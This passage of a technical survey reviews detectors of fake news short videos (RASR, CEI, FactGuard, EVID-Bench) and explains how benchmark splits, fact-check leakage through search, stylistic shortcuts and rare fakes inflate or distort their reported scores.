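4. Three language models write analyses of the frames, the text and the sound. Their instructions include the topic and the eight retrieved videos.
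5. RASR compares each analysis with the analyses of the retrieved videos. If the average similarity is below 0.75, it has the model write a new analysis or marks the existing one as unreliable.

Step 5 is meant to catch invented details, but it only measures how similar the analyses are. An analysis that repeats a common mistake can pass, while one that correctly points out how a video differs from the others can fail.

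To test the search, Li and colleagues replaced some of the retrieved videos with random ones. Accuracy on FakeSV fell from 85.6% to 85.1% when 30% of the videos were random, and to 84.6% when half were. Replacing half of the videos therefore removed about half of the 2.1 points that the search adds, which suggests that the content of the retrieved videos matters.

RASR's lead over DOCTOR, the next best detector, is less certain, at 0.7 points on FakeSV and 0.9 on FakeTT. Li and colleagues used a relabelled FakeTT, which they list as 495 fake and 1,497 real videos, whereas the published corpus has more fake videos than real ones. With those proportions, a detector that labelled every video real would score 75%, and RASR scored 79.9%. But their FakeTT scores for TikTec and FANVM are identical to those Bu and colleagues published for the original labels, so at least some of the detectors seem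 to have been tested on different labels from RASR.

Li and colleagues also do not say which videos are in the store. Each stored video carries its label, so if the store contains other posts about the same story, RASR may be copying their labels. In one test, they trained on all topics but one and tested on the remaining one. RASR averaged 84.2% on FakeSV in this test, and DOCTOR 83.3%. If the store also excluded the tested topic, RASR's lead is less likely to come from copying labels.

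### CEI: one model judges the content, another searches

A web search can find evidence that no video in a corpus contains. CEI, the system in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, uses two copies of GPT-4o and a small trained model. Both copies receive the post's text and eight frames that NVKE selected. They work separately so that a first impression of the video does not influence how the second copy interprets the evidence.

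1. The content checker analyses the post alone and estimates the probability that it is fake.
2. The searching checker works out what it needs to know and writes a search query.
3. Another prompt shortens the query and makes it more specific. The search engine DuckDuckGo returns five short extracts from web pages.
4. The searching checker either writes another query or, if it has enough evidence, gives its own probability that the video is fake.
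5. The small model, called the judge, encodes the post's text, the on-screen text, both checkers' reasoning, the search results and the frames. It joins them by self-attention and concatenation and calculates a score for "real" and a score for "fake".
6. CEI adds the checkers' probabilities, $p_c$ and $p_e$, to the judge's "fake" score:

$$s_1' = s_1 + \gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}\right).$$

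Training adjusts $\gamma$ from a starting value of 1. Suppose the judge's scores are 1.0 for real and 0.6 for fake, the content checker's probability is 0.3 and the searching checker's is 0.9. The expression in brackets is then 0.68, which raises the "fake" score to 1.28 and changes the verdict to fake.

The first four rows of the table come from the CEI paper's experiments. The last two follow from its counts of how often each checker agreed with the label.

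| Accuracy (%) | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| Full CEI | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| Without the searching checker | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Without the content checker | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Without the rewriting of queries | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Searching checker's own verdict | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| Content checker's own verdict | 69.6 | 60.9 |

Removing the searching checker hurts the system more than removing the content checker, but the searching checker's own verdicts are poor. On FakeTT it missed only 14 of 99 fakes but wrongly flagged 101 of 200 real videos. One likely reason is that it treats a lack of confirmation as a sign of falsehood. This worked well for a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon, which the checker correctly called fake after finding no credible report of an impact. News outlets would certainly have covered a real one. But a true story about a small local accident may also be missing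 from five search extracts.

The judge is therefore essential, because it learns when to discount the checkers. When they disagreed, it agreed with the searching checker in 93 of 181 cases on FakeSV and 49 of 98 on FakeTT, so it favored neither checker overall. It was right in 83% of these cases on FakeSV and 87% on FakeTT. The CEI paper uses a small trained model partly because it can learn patterns specific to a corpus, such as typical wording. Some of CEI's accuracy therefore comes from patterns learned from FakeSV and FakeTT, not from the evidence it finds.

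CEI beat the next best system, ExMRD, by 0.7 points on FakeSV and 2.3 on FakeTT, or about four videos out of 542 and seven out of 299. The FakeSV lead is doubtful, because ExMRD's own paper reports 86.9%, higher than CEI's score, on a test set of the same size.

### FactGuard: deciding when to search

CEI's searching checker runs on every video, even those that the content checker could judge alone. FactGuard, by Li and colleagues, trains one vision-language model to decide whether it needs help. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first reasons about the post. It then either gives up the option of using tools or calls one or both of the following:

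- FactProbe sends a question to a web search engine and returns the titles and extracts of the top results, excluding social media.
- ClipScout takes a time range, such as 0:10 to 0:20, and returns four frames from it in a single picture. The model can use it only once per video.

After reading the results, the model reasons again and gives its verdict. In one example, a post claimed that people in a Toronto bar had cheered when the basketball player Kevin Durant was injured. The model used FactProbe to check whether fans had cheered and ClipScout to get frames from the ten seconds around the injury. The search results confirmed the story, the crowd in the frames appeared to be cheering, and the model correctly answered "real".

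Training had two stages. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, received the correct labels and wrote examples of when to call a tool and how to use the results. FactGuard learned from the best of these, then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method that also trained Fact-R1. The reward combines points for a correct verdict and the right format, penalties for false alarms and missed fakes, and a term for tools:

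| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tool used | Bonus | Penalty |
| No tool used | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues designed this term to discourage unnecessary searches, but it seems to encourage them. If the bonus and the penalty are both 1, a model that is right 90% of the time after a search gains 0.8 on average from searching, while a model that is right 40% of the time loses 0.2. The term therefore encourages searches on easy videos, where the model would have been right anyway, and discourages them on hard ones. The points for a correct verdict encourage searching when it helps, so the net effect depends on the size of each reward.

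FactGuard scored 79.3% on FakeSV, 75.3% on FakeTT and 83.0% on FakeVV, which is 3.7, 0.9 and 1.8 points more than Fact-R1, which cannot search. Tools alone raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy by only about two points, to 57.6% on FakeSV and 56.8% on FakeTT. Training added about 20 points more, but it also taught the model what fakes in these corpora look like. The ablations do not include the trained model with its tools switched off, so they do not measure how much the searches contribute. Removing the tool term from the reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on FakeSV and 0.6 on FakeTT.

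The penalties do let moderators trade recall for precision. When Li and colleagues penalized false alarms twice as heavily as missed fakes, precision on FakeSV rose from 82.2% to 83.2%, but recall fell from 80.6% to 75.0%.

### EVID-Bench: videos that require a search

FakeSV and FakeTT contain many videos that a detector can label correctly from style alone, so they are a weak test of searching. Yu and colleagues built EVID-Bench to test searching directly. They took genuine YouTube videos and had nine professional editors cut, reorder or combine them. For other videos, they swapped faces with software or added objects and whole segments with a video generator. The 222 resulting videos cover nine kinds of manipulation. The people who made each video listed what was false in it in three to five points.

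The models receive 64 frames from a video, without its sound or title. They write a YouTube query, compare these frames with a video they find, list what seems false, and decide whether to search again, up to six times. Three language models then check which of the known false points appear in the answer. On a sample of GPT-5.5's answers, their majority verdict matched that of three human annotators on 94.5% of the points.

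GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models, with 61.4% of the points found and all points found in 43.2% of the videos. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 58.3% and 38.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini came last with 47.0% and 26.1%. GPT-5.5's results vary greatly between types:

| Manipulation | Points found (%) | Videos fully explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped faces | 11 | 4 |
| Inserted AI-generated segment | 17 | 8 |
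| Added, removed or replaced objects | 14 | 4 |
| Crucial part left out | 73 | 60 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 55 | 36 |
| Shots rearranged to change the mood | 74 | 52 |
| Unrelated videos joined into a false story | 82 | 52 |
| Scale of an event exaggerated or played down | 99 | 87 |
| Real footage given a false context | 88 | 84 |

Each type has only 23 to 27 videos, so one video changes the last column by about four points, but the gap between generated and edited material is far larger. When an editor combines several videos, each one contains names and places to search for, and the original shows what the editor changed. With generated material, models often found related footage but mistook the generated segment for a clip from another real video, or missed a replaced object because the rest of the scene matched.

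Three researchers with video-editing experience, who could search the web, tried 54 of the videos. They found 57.5% of the points overall, close to GPT-5.5. They did better than GPT-5.5 on videos with generated material (65% of the points, compared with about 14%) and worse on videos that combined several sources (48%, compared with between 82% and 99%). A person and a model working together might therefore do better than either alone.

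More searching did not always help. In one CPR training video, Yu and colleagues had swapped the faces of three instructors. With six searches, GPT-5.5 found the original and identified all three swaps. With eight, it also found an unrelated Red Cross tutorial, treated the differences between the two courses as signs of forgery, and identified only one swap.

The scores may also partly reflect guessing. Gemini-3.1-Pro found the original for 32% of the videos but identified 55.9% of the false points. Part of the difference is explained by other footage of the same event, which can also serve as evidence. But the instructions for the comparison step describe the input as a suspected forgery, list the types of manipulation and ask for three to five false points, so a model could guess some without useful evidence. Running the same instructions without a search would measure how many false points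 a model can guess.

The choice of videos also affects the scores. Yu and colleagues kept a video only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro had failed to see through it without searching, so EVID-Bench leaves out fakes that are easy to spot. The instructions weakened this filter, because they asked whether the video looked natural and told the models not to speculate about manipulation. The models might have noticed more if told to expect a forgery. The filter could also put GPT-5.5 and Gemini at a disadvantage against the seven models not used in it.

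All 222 videos are fakes, so the main scores don't measure false alarms. Yu and colleagues measured these separately on 60 genuine videos. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrongly found manipulation in 10 of them (16.7%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each made this mistake in 3 (5.0%). Most of these errors involved everyday clips and product reviews, where cuts are routine. This test did not include GPT-5.5, the best model, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better on both tests.

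### Does the search find the fact-check?

Searching can inflate scores on FakeSV and FakeTT. Every fake in these datasets got its label from a published fact-check, so a system that searches for the story may find that article and copy its verdict. The score would then not show how well the system handles stories that no one has fact-checked. The same problem arises when a model remembers debunkings from pretraining.

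To guard against this, the search in the CEI paper returns only pages published before the fact-check of the story. This should exclude the article the label is based on, but an earlier article about the same rumour could still appear in the results. GPT-4o's training data may also include articles that the search excludes.

It is also unclear how the date limit works for real videos, which have no debunking article and get their labels from official news reports. If the limit also removes those reports, the searching checker loses the best evidence that the stories are true, which could partly explain why it flagged so many real videos. If the limit applies only to fakes, the system can find reports from any date for real videos, and the judge could learn to tell the classes apart from that difference alone.

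Li and colleagues describe no date limit on FactGuard's web searches and no block on fact-checking sites. The searches leave out social media, but a question about a rumour from FakeTT could easily lead to the Snopes article that supplied the label. FakeVV has a similar problem, because each of its fakes is a genuine headline with one name changed, and the original is probably still online. FactGuard's scores suggest that it doesn't benefit much from finding these pages. It scores 75.3% on FakeTT, less than one point above Fact-R1, and a system that regularly found and understood the Snopes articles should score much higher.

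NEED has the same problem with videos instead of web pages. People make debunking videos about false stories, so finding one in an event strongly suggests that the event's other videos are fake. EVID-Bench avoids the problem because its makers created the fakes and nobody had published a fact-check of them. But they chose source videos that a search could find, whereas the original of a fake circulating online may be private or deleted.

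A fairer test on FakeSV or FakeTT would allow only pages and videos that were online when the post went up, with the same rule for real and fake posts. It would also score stories with an earlier fact-check separately from stories without one. The date limit requires an archive of dated web pages, because a live search engine returns different results from month to month and may list an old page under the date of its last update.

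## How reliance on few fact-checks distorts test scores

Each corpus draws thousands of labels from a few hundred fact-checked stories. A recent version of the Fake Video Corpus (FVC), for example, has 2,764 videos about 305 events. Videos about one story usually share a label, so a detector that never searches the web can still raise its score by learning which stories fact-checkers found false, without learning to recognize false stories in general. Small differences between detectors' scores are also less meaningful than they seem, because several hundred test videos may cover only a few dozen stories.

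### Most events have one label

*Nip Rumors in the Bud* finds that one label outnumbers the other by more than 4 to 1 in 85.5% of events in FakeSV, 79.0% in FakeTT and 98.4% in FVC. Most events contain only real or only fake videos. FVC is the most lopsided because its builders searched for copies of each original, and most copies repeat the original's claim.

When one label outnumbers the other by more than 4 to 1 among an event's videos, that label is right for over 80% of them. A program can therefore score above 80% on these events by recognising the event and repeating its more common label, without checking whether any video is accurate.

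The table gives a lower and a higher estimate of what such a program would score on a whole corpus if all events were the same size. Both assume 50% accuracy on the more balanced events. The lower estimate assumes that the labels in every lopsided event are split just over 4 to 1, and the higher one assumes that every lopsided event has a single label. The higher estimate is probably closer, since most events have a single label.

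| Corpus | Lopsided events (%) | Always "fake" (%) | Event's usual label, lower estimate (%) | Event's usual label, higher estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeSV | 85.5 | 50 | 76 | 93 |
| FakeTT | 79.0 | 59 | 74 | 90 |
| FVC | 98.4 | 59 | 80 | 99 |

A random split makes this strategy possible. If four fifths of the videos go into training, a test video from a seven-video event has, on average, 4.8 of the event's other six videos in the training set. The chance that it has none is $0.2^6$, or about one in 16,000.

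Some of the imbalance comes from small events. An event with one video can have only one label, and if coin tosses decided the labels in seven-video events, one such event in eight would still pass the 4-to-1 mark. A model also can't guess the label of a one-video event from other videos of that event in training, because there are none. The percentages count events, so the share of videos in lopsided events may differ.

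Researchers studying written rumours met the same problem earlier. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) criticises the common practice of splitting a corpus post by post, which puts posts about the same event in both the training and test sets. Posts about an event resemble each other, so the scores overestimate how well a detector will do on new events. *It's about Time* (2023) found that BERT correctly classified most test posts on topics that also appeared in training, and that its errors were often on posts about new or different topics.

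*A Corpus of Debunked and Verified User-Generated Videos* took an early precaution in its 2018 tests by keeping all copies of a video in the same fold. However, later tests of HFN still used random splits.

### Splitting by event or by date

A temporal split, which trains on older videos and tests on newer ones, resembles real use more closely than an event split and might seem harder. On FakeSV it is mostly easier. Qi and colleagues tested five detectors both ways:

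| Detector | Accuracy by event (%) | Accuracy by date (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, vocal emotion and engagement figures (2019) | 68.64 | 71.89 | +3.25 |
| Word statistics from titles and comments (2020) | 71.45 | 75.58 | +4.13 |
| TikTec | 75.04 | 74.45 | −0.59 |
| FANVM | 75.07 | 78.32 | +3.25 |
| SV-FEND | 79.31 | 81.05 | +1.74 |

Four of the five classifiers did better with the date split than with the event split, even though the date split left only 70% of the videos for training, compared with 80% for the event split. Qi and colleagues attribute the gain to long-running hoaxes, and in 39% of the events with debunking videos, fakes appeared after a debunking. In one of their examples, a false story and its debunkings return around the mid-autumn festival each September. The classifier based on word statistics gained most, which fits this explanation because recurring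 rumours tend to use similar words.

The evidence is inconclusive. The test by date uses about 540 videos, so each score has a margin of error of at least three points. It also uses the same videos for all five detectors, so an easy batch would raise most of the scores together.

Other sources also suggest that old fakes recur. In the 2018 edition of the Fake Video Corpus, the median Facebook copy of a fake appeared 148 days after the original, compared with 3 days for a real video. The team concluded that many of the fakes posted at any given time are old ones that someone has probably already debunked.

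Recognising old hoaxes is useful to a platform, but a temporal split combines that task with judging new stories in a single score. Suppose 30% of the test videos repeat stories from the training set, and a detector labels 95% of these correctly but only 75% of the videos about new stories. Its overall score is 81%, and a reader can't tell from this figure how well it will do on new stories.

The newest detectors can benefit directly from the overlap. *Self-Reflective Multi-modal Reasoning for Short-Video Fake News Detection* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model and gives uncertain videos a further review, for which it retrieves real and fake training videos about the same event. This retrieval can only help if the test events also occur in training. The system scored 91.3% on FakeSV and 92.3% on FakeTT, the highest scores on either corpus so far. How much the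 extra review contributed depends on how many test videos shared an event with training videos.

Old stories are less of a problem in some other corpora. Fewer than 5% of the written rumours that *It's about Time* examines are long-standing, and most posts on a topic appear within a short time. Splitting these rumours chronologically removes most of the overlap between training and test data and makes the test harder.

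On FakeTT, a temporal split also changes the mix of labels. The most recent 15% of the videos are 33% fake, while the rest are 63% fake. A detector trained on the older, mostly fake videos then labels many real videos as fake. Accuracy on this test can therefore drop because the proportions changed, even if the detector separates real from fake as well as before.

### Hundreds of videos, dozens of stories

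Even a strict event split leaves a problem of sample size, because a detector tends to make the same mistake on all the videos about one story. Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household, because the answers aren't independent. The usual correction calculates an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of test videos, $m$ is the number per event, and $r$ is the correlation between errors on two videos from the same event. An $r$ of 0 means errors within an event are unrelated, and an $r$ of 1 means the detector gets each event entirely right or entirely wrong.

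A fifth of FakeTT is about 398 videos, with about seven per event. If $r$ is 0.5, the effective size is 398 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or about 100. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

so for a detector with 85% accuracy it doubles from 3.5 points to 7.

| Correlation of errors within an event | Effective number of videos | Margin of error (points) |
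|---|---|---|
| 0 | 398 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 181 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 57 | 9.3 |

The correlation of 0.5 between errors on videos about the same event is an assumption, but SV-FEND's results on FakeSV make it plausible. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.75 points across the five rounds. If errors were independent, the standard deviation should be only 1.5 points for rounds of about 731 videos. The variance is 3.4 times as large as expected, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 when there are about six videos per event.

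Five rounds are too few for a firm estimate, and differences between training runs also add to the spread. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for both BERT and TikTec, and a value below zero for FANVM because its five scores hardly differed.

These margins are larger than most published improvements. CEVA beat ExMRD by 1.1 points on FakeSV and 2.4 on FakeTT. Xu and colleagues report leads of 1.1 and 3.0 points over the best earlier detector. *T3SVFND* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 2.5 and 3.3 points on FakeSV's two splits.

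However, the margin of error for a single score overstates the uncertainty in comparing two detectors on the same videos. Hard stories lower both scores, and only the videos on which the detectors disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, of 398 videos, only detector A is right on 20 and only detector B is right on 12. A leads by eight videos, or 2.0 points. The margin on this lead is about 2.8 points, compared with 5.0 if the detectors had been tested on different sets of 398 videos. Both margins are calculated as if the videos were independent. If the 32 disagreements come from five or six events, the margin is wider.

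A better method is to resample whole events. The researcher draws events at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, calculates the difference in accuracy between the two detectors, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results then reflects the number of events. This requires both detectors' verdicts on every test video, so it's impossible when a paper copies a rival's score from an earlier publication.

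### What an event split rules out

Splitting a dataset by event prevents a detector from memorising the test stories during training, because the training videos don't include them. The *CEVA* paper points out that this split also stops near-duplicate footage from passing for verification across events. SV-FEND's 79.3% and CEVA's 88.0% on FakeSV with this split must therefore come mainly from patterns that hold across stories. Pretrained language models are a partial exception, since their pretraining data may have included the debunkings.

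The reply does not show what the detector learned. It may have learned a real sign of falsehood, such as footage that doesn't fit the title, or a pattern specific to the corpus, such as the kind of account that posts its real videos. Both carry over from one FakeSV event to another, so splitting the data by event can't separate them. Testing on a different corpus helps, because a pattern specific to FakeSV should be of little use on FakeTT.

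### Testing on another corpus

*Nip Rumors in the Bud* trains five published detectors on one corpus and tests them on another, without adapting them to the new videos. One of the five, REAL, is an add-on that compares a video with typical real and fake examples, and it runs here on top of SV-FEND. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the training corpus named first.

| Detector | FakeTT to FakeSV | FVC to FakeSV | FakeSV to FakeTT | FVC to FakeTT | FakeSV to FVC | FakeTT to FVC |
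|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fake" | 49.9 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| FANVM | 51.4 | 50.9 | 57.5 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| SV-FEND | 53.5 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| FakingRecipe | 62.5 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| ExMRD | 50.5 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 56.9 | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| REAL | 54.8 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 58.6 |

All 30 scores lie between 48% and 63%. On FakeTT and FVC, only 12 of the 20 scores beat answering "fake" every time, by at most 4.3 points. Some of these small leads also reflect little ability to tell fake videos from real ones. SV-FEND scores 61.0% on FVC, but its macro-F1 is 45.0, not far above the 37 for always answering "fake", so it must have given most videos the same label.

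ExMRD's score fell the most, from 86.9% when its developers trained and tested it on FakeSV to 50.5% after training on FakeTT. Its macro-F1 was 34.8, which means it gave almost every video the same label. The drop is surprising because ExMRD's small classifier works from notes that GPT-4o-mini writes about each video, and those notes should be as informative on one corpus as on another. The classifier still seems to have learned patterns specific to FakeTT.

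FakingRecipe, which models how the uploader chose and edited the material, was the most stable, scoring 60% to 63% in every pairing. Its approach may carry over somewhat better than the others, but it still scored more than 20 points lower on FakeSV than when it was trained on that dataset.

Unfamiliar stories are only one possible cause, because the corpora also differ in language, platform and date. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* also ran the detectors with their default settings. SV-FEND's default text encoder is a BERT trained on Chinese, so the language mismatch may partly explain its scores on the English corpora.

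Language is probably not the main obstacle, though, because training on Chinese videos prepared detectors better for each English corpus, on average, than training on the other English corpus did. The five detectors averaged 60.7% on FakeTT after training on FakeSV, the Chinese corpus, and 56.6% after training on FVC. On FVC, they averaged 60.3% after training on FakeSV and 58.7% after training on FakeTT. FakeSV is the largest of the three corpora, which may have helped.

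The same paper compares the corpora's neural network embeddings using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two sets of data points. Different corpora were farther apart than a corpus and a copy of itself with heavy noise in the frames and errors in the text. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* attributes this to changing news topics, but the measure can't separate the effect of topic from the effects of language, platform or editing style.

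Tests within a single corpus suggest that a new topic alone lowers scores less than a new corpus does. On FakeSV topics that Li and colleagues left out of training, RASR averaged only 1.4 points below its ordinary score. Other methods did less well. With disaster videos left out of training, CMRF, a general method for handling new domains, scored 79.8% on them, while MDFEND, which comes from research on text and images, scored 61.4%. But the test videos still had the same platforms, annotators and labelling rules as the training videos, and RASR may have had labelled videos on the missing topic in its store.

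In 2019, Palod and colleagues trained detectors on VAVD, the volunteer-labelled corpus, and tested them on the Fake Video Corpus. Both consist of YouTube videos, but they cover different stories and were labelled differently. The table compares the results with those of detectors trained on a separate part of the Fake Video Corpus.

| Macro-F1 on the same 30% of the Fake Video Corpus | Trained on the rest of that corpus | Trained on VAVD |
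|---|---|---|
| Random forest on simple features | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Decision tree on simple features | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| UCNet, which uses comments | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The simple features include capital letters, violent words and clickbait phrases in the title, and the ratio of dislikes to likes. VAVD contains only videos with more than 0.3 dislikes per like, so a cut-off for this ratio that works there may be useless on ordinary videos.

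UCNet lost only six points, probably because viewers call fakes "fake" in both corpora. The test set has 54 videos, so each one changes accuracy by about two points. That makes the size of UCNet's loss uncertain, but the random forest's drop is too large to be due to chance.

### Better transfer from larger models

Xu and colleagues report much better transfer. Their system reached 76.2% on FakeSV after training on FakeTT, and 72.2% in the other direction. They report that it beat the best earlier detectors by 13.7 and 9.2 points, respectively.

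The new system's scores and the best earlier ones are less comparable than they look. The new scores correspond to 413 of 542 videos on FakeSV and 216 of 299 on FakeTT, and those totals match the sizes of the corpora's usual test sets, which are split by date. The best earlier scores, 62.5% and 63.0%, match those in *Nip Rumors in the Bud*, which come from tests on whole corpora. The difference matters for FakeTT, where answering "real" every time scores 66.9% on the test set split by date, only 5.3 points below the new system. The FakeSV result is stronger, at 20 points above always choosing the most common label.

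Xu and colleagues train a large vision-language model on written reasoning. Because the model is pretrained, it may well transfer between corpora better than the older detectors do. It still scored 15 points lower on FakeSV and 20 points lower on FakeTT when it was trained on a different corpus than when it was trained on the one used for testing.

Further training can also make a large model worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. Luo and colleagues tested their reasoning detector on FakeTT without training it on that corpus. Its F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the base model. The base model labeled most videos real and caught only 35% of the fakes. The trained detector looked for odd textures and sensational presentation, which it often found in real TikTok videos because ordinary users also add effects and captions.

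### Learning what official news looks like

FakeSV requires an official news report for a video to count as real. This rule explains many of the cues other than truth that a detector can learn from the dataset. The real videos come mostly from verified accounts and have a journalistic style, so a detector can lower its training loss by recognising videos that look like a news organisation made them.

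Qi and colleagues found that real and debunking videos appear more often than fakes between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., while fakes are more common between 7 p.m. and 8 a.m. This looks like the difference between newsroom hours and leisure hours. A rule based on posting time would make no sense as a test of truth, but it would help on FakeSV, and the system by Xu and colleagues takes posting time as an input.

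An event split doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut. It also doesn't separate uploaders, so an outlet that reports on dozens of events can appear in both training and test data. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) tested the equivalent problem in written news and found that scores fell significantly when no outlet appeared in both sets. A longer time gap between training and test articles had no clear effect. For video, a split that separates both events and uploaders would show how much a detector relies on familiar accounts.

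*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines an extreme case, a popular collection of written news in which all the real articles come from the Reuters news agency and the fakes come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only the subject category, and none of the text, reached an F1 of 1.000 because the real and fake articles share no categories. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles, and with an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test documents had an exact copy in the training set.

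Verma then removed the category, the agency's name and the duplicates, and F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the classifier's 1,000 most telling words. The difference in editorial style ran through the whole text, so no short list of deletions could remove it. When Verma tested the classifiers on a separately built collection of political claims, they did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57.

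A more powerful model did not solve the problem. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, scored higher than the simple word-based classifier on familiar topics, but its score fell more than twice as much on unfamiliar ones. Stronger encoders may likewise raise scores on FakeSV partly by getting better at recognizing the style of official news.

FakeSV is less extreme than Verma's corpus. Its real videos come from many accounts, some uploaders of fakes are verified, and no single signal identifies the label. The best event-split scores are in the high eighties, not at 99%. The comparison shows how a shortcut can survive cleaning, but not how large the shortcut is in FakeSV.

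Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measure how much a model relies on a shortcut. They build a training set in which, for example, most misinformation has a negative tone and most real news a positive one, and then reverse the pairing in the test set. On Pheme, a corpus of Twitter rumours, the language model DeBERTa had learned to rely on tone, and its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0%, far below chance.

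The team deliberately exaggerated the link between tone and label, so the size of the drop in scores doesn't predict what happens in ordinary use. The effect also varied between corpora. Reversing the tone made no difference on one, and scores on a few others were higher with a reversed shortcut.

A similar test for video would need true stories from anonymous bystanders and false ones from polished, verified accounts. FakeSV largely lacks true bystander videos, so someone would have to collect them and verify them without relying on official coverage.

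Benchmarks for detecting AI-generated video have a related weakness. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, audited four that take their real clips from only one or two collections, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection. A video file stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. On one benchmark, counting the frames of each kind in a file separated real clips from generated ones with an AUC of 0.999, without using the images themselves.

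This is a concern for corpora such as FMNV, whose builders cut or dubbed many of the fakes themselves. Saving an edited clip adds a round of encoding that the untouched real videos lack. Re-encoding every video with the same settings removes only some of the traces this leaves. After Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded all the clips and equalised their length, the frame counts still gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.63 on three of the four benchmarks.

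### Scores when fakes are rare

A detector may also need a new decision threshold for new videos. Cakiroglu and colleagues set thresholds so that each detector would wrongly flag 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark. Four types of detector then flagged 15% or more of the real clips in at least one other collection. Resetting the threshold on real clips from the new collection brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors caught fewer generated clips.

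Verma found that the threshold and the mix of labels can account for much of an apparent drop in scores. On new topics, the word-based classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but it was 0.94 when Verma resampled the test set to restore the original share of fakes. Part of the collapse in the transfer tests on video may have the same cause, particularly for ExMRD, which gave nearly every FakeSV video the same label. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* also finds that confident predictions on an unfamiliar corpus are more often right than doubtful ones, so the detector's probabilities are still somewhat informative.

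Choosing a better threshold can't remove the effect of rarity, which would cut UCNet's precision from 0.88 to about 0.05 if 1% of videos were fake. If $\pi$ is the share of fakes, $R$ the share of fakes that the detector catches and $F$ the share of real videos that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

On FakeSV, *CEVA* reports that its detector catches 87.7% of fakes and correctly labels 88.2% of real videos, so it wrongly flags the other 11.8%. If both rates held for 10,000 uploads, the results would be as follows.

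| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,387 | 590 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 877 | 1,062 | 45 |
| 100 | 88 | 1,168 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,179 | 0.7 |

If 1% of uploads are fake and the detector catches 88% of them, it can wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of real videos for half of its flags to be right. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more fakes through.

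This calculation assumes that a platform runs the detector on every video, but moderators can run it only on videos that users have reported or that are spreading unusually fast. If one in ten of those is fake, precision rises to 45%. A person can then check the flagged videos before the platform acts. The calculation also assumes that the detector performs as well on the platform as it does on FakeSV, and the transfer tests give little reason to expect that.

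## Training and adapting detectors for new events

The most direct way to prepare a detector for a new event is to label some videos about it and train the detector further on them. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* argues that this comes too late, because the false story has already spread by the time anyone labels the videos. Some researchers instead change the original training so that the detector depends less on the particular stories in its training data. Others let the detector keep learning from unlabelled videos while it is in use, which is known as test-time adaptation.

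### Hiding the event from the classifier

EANN (Event Adversarial Neural Networks), a 2018 detector for posts with text and an image, trains two classifiers on the same features. One predicts whether a post is real or fake. The other, which *MViR* (2026) calls an event discriminator, predicts which event the post is about. The encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, learns to help the label classifier and hinder the event discriminator by minimising

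$$L = L_{\text{label}}-\lambda L_{\text{event}}.$$

The two terms are the cross-entropy losses of the two classifiers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The discriminator, meanwhile, is trained to lower $L_{\text{event}}$. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the discriminator lets the feature extractor and the discriminator learn at the same time. It passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by $-\lambda$, so the features change in ways that make the event harder to recognise.

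The penalty for recognising the event works poorly when each event has only one label, as most do in FakeSV, FakeTT and FVC. Suppose a corpus has 100 events of equal size, 50 entirely fake and 50 entirely real. An event discriminator with no information has a loss of ln 100, or 4.61. If the features reveal only the label, the discriminator can rule out half the events, and its loss drops to ln 50, or 3.91. The label loss also drops, from 0.69 to 0. With $\lambda = 1$ the two changes cancel, so the encoder gains nothing by learning to separate real from fake. A smaller $\lambda$ avoids this but also weakens the penalty.

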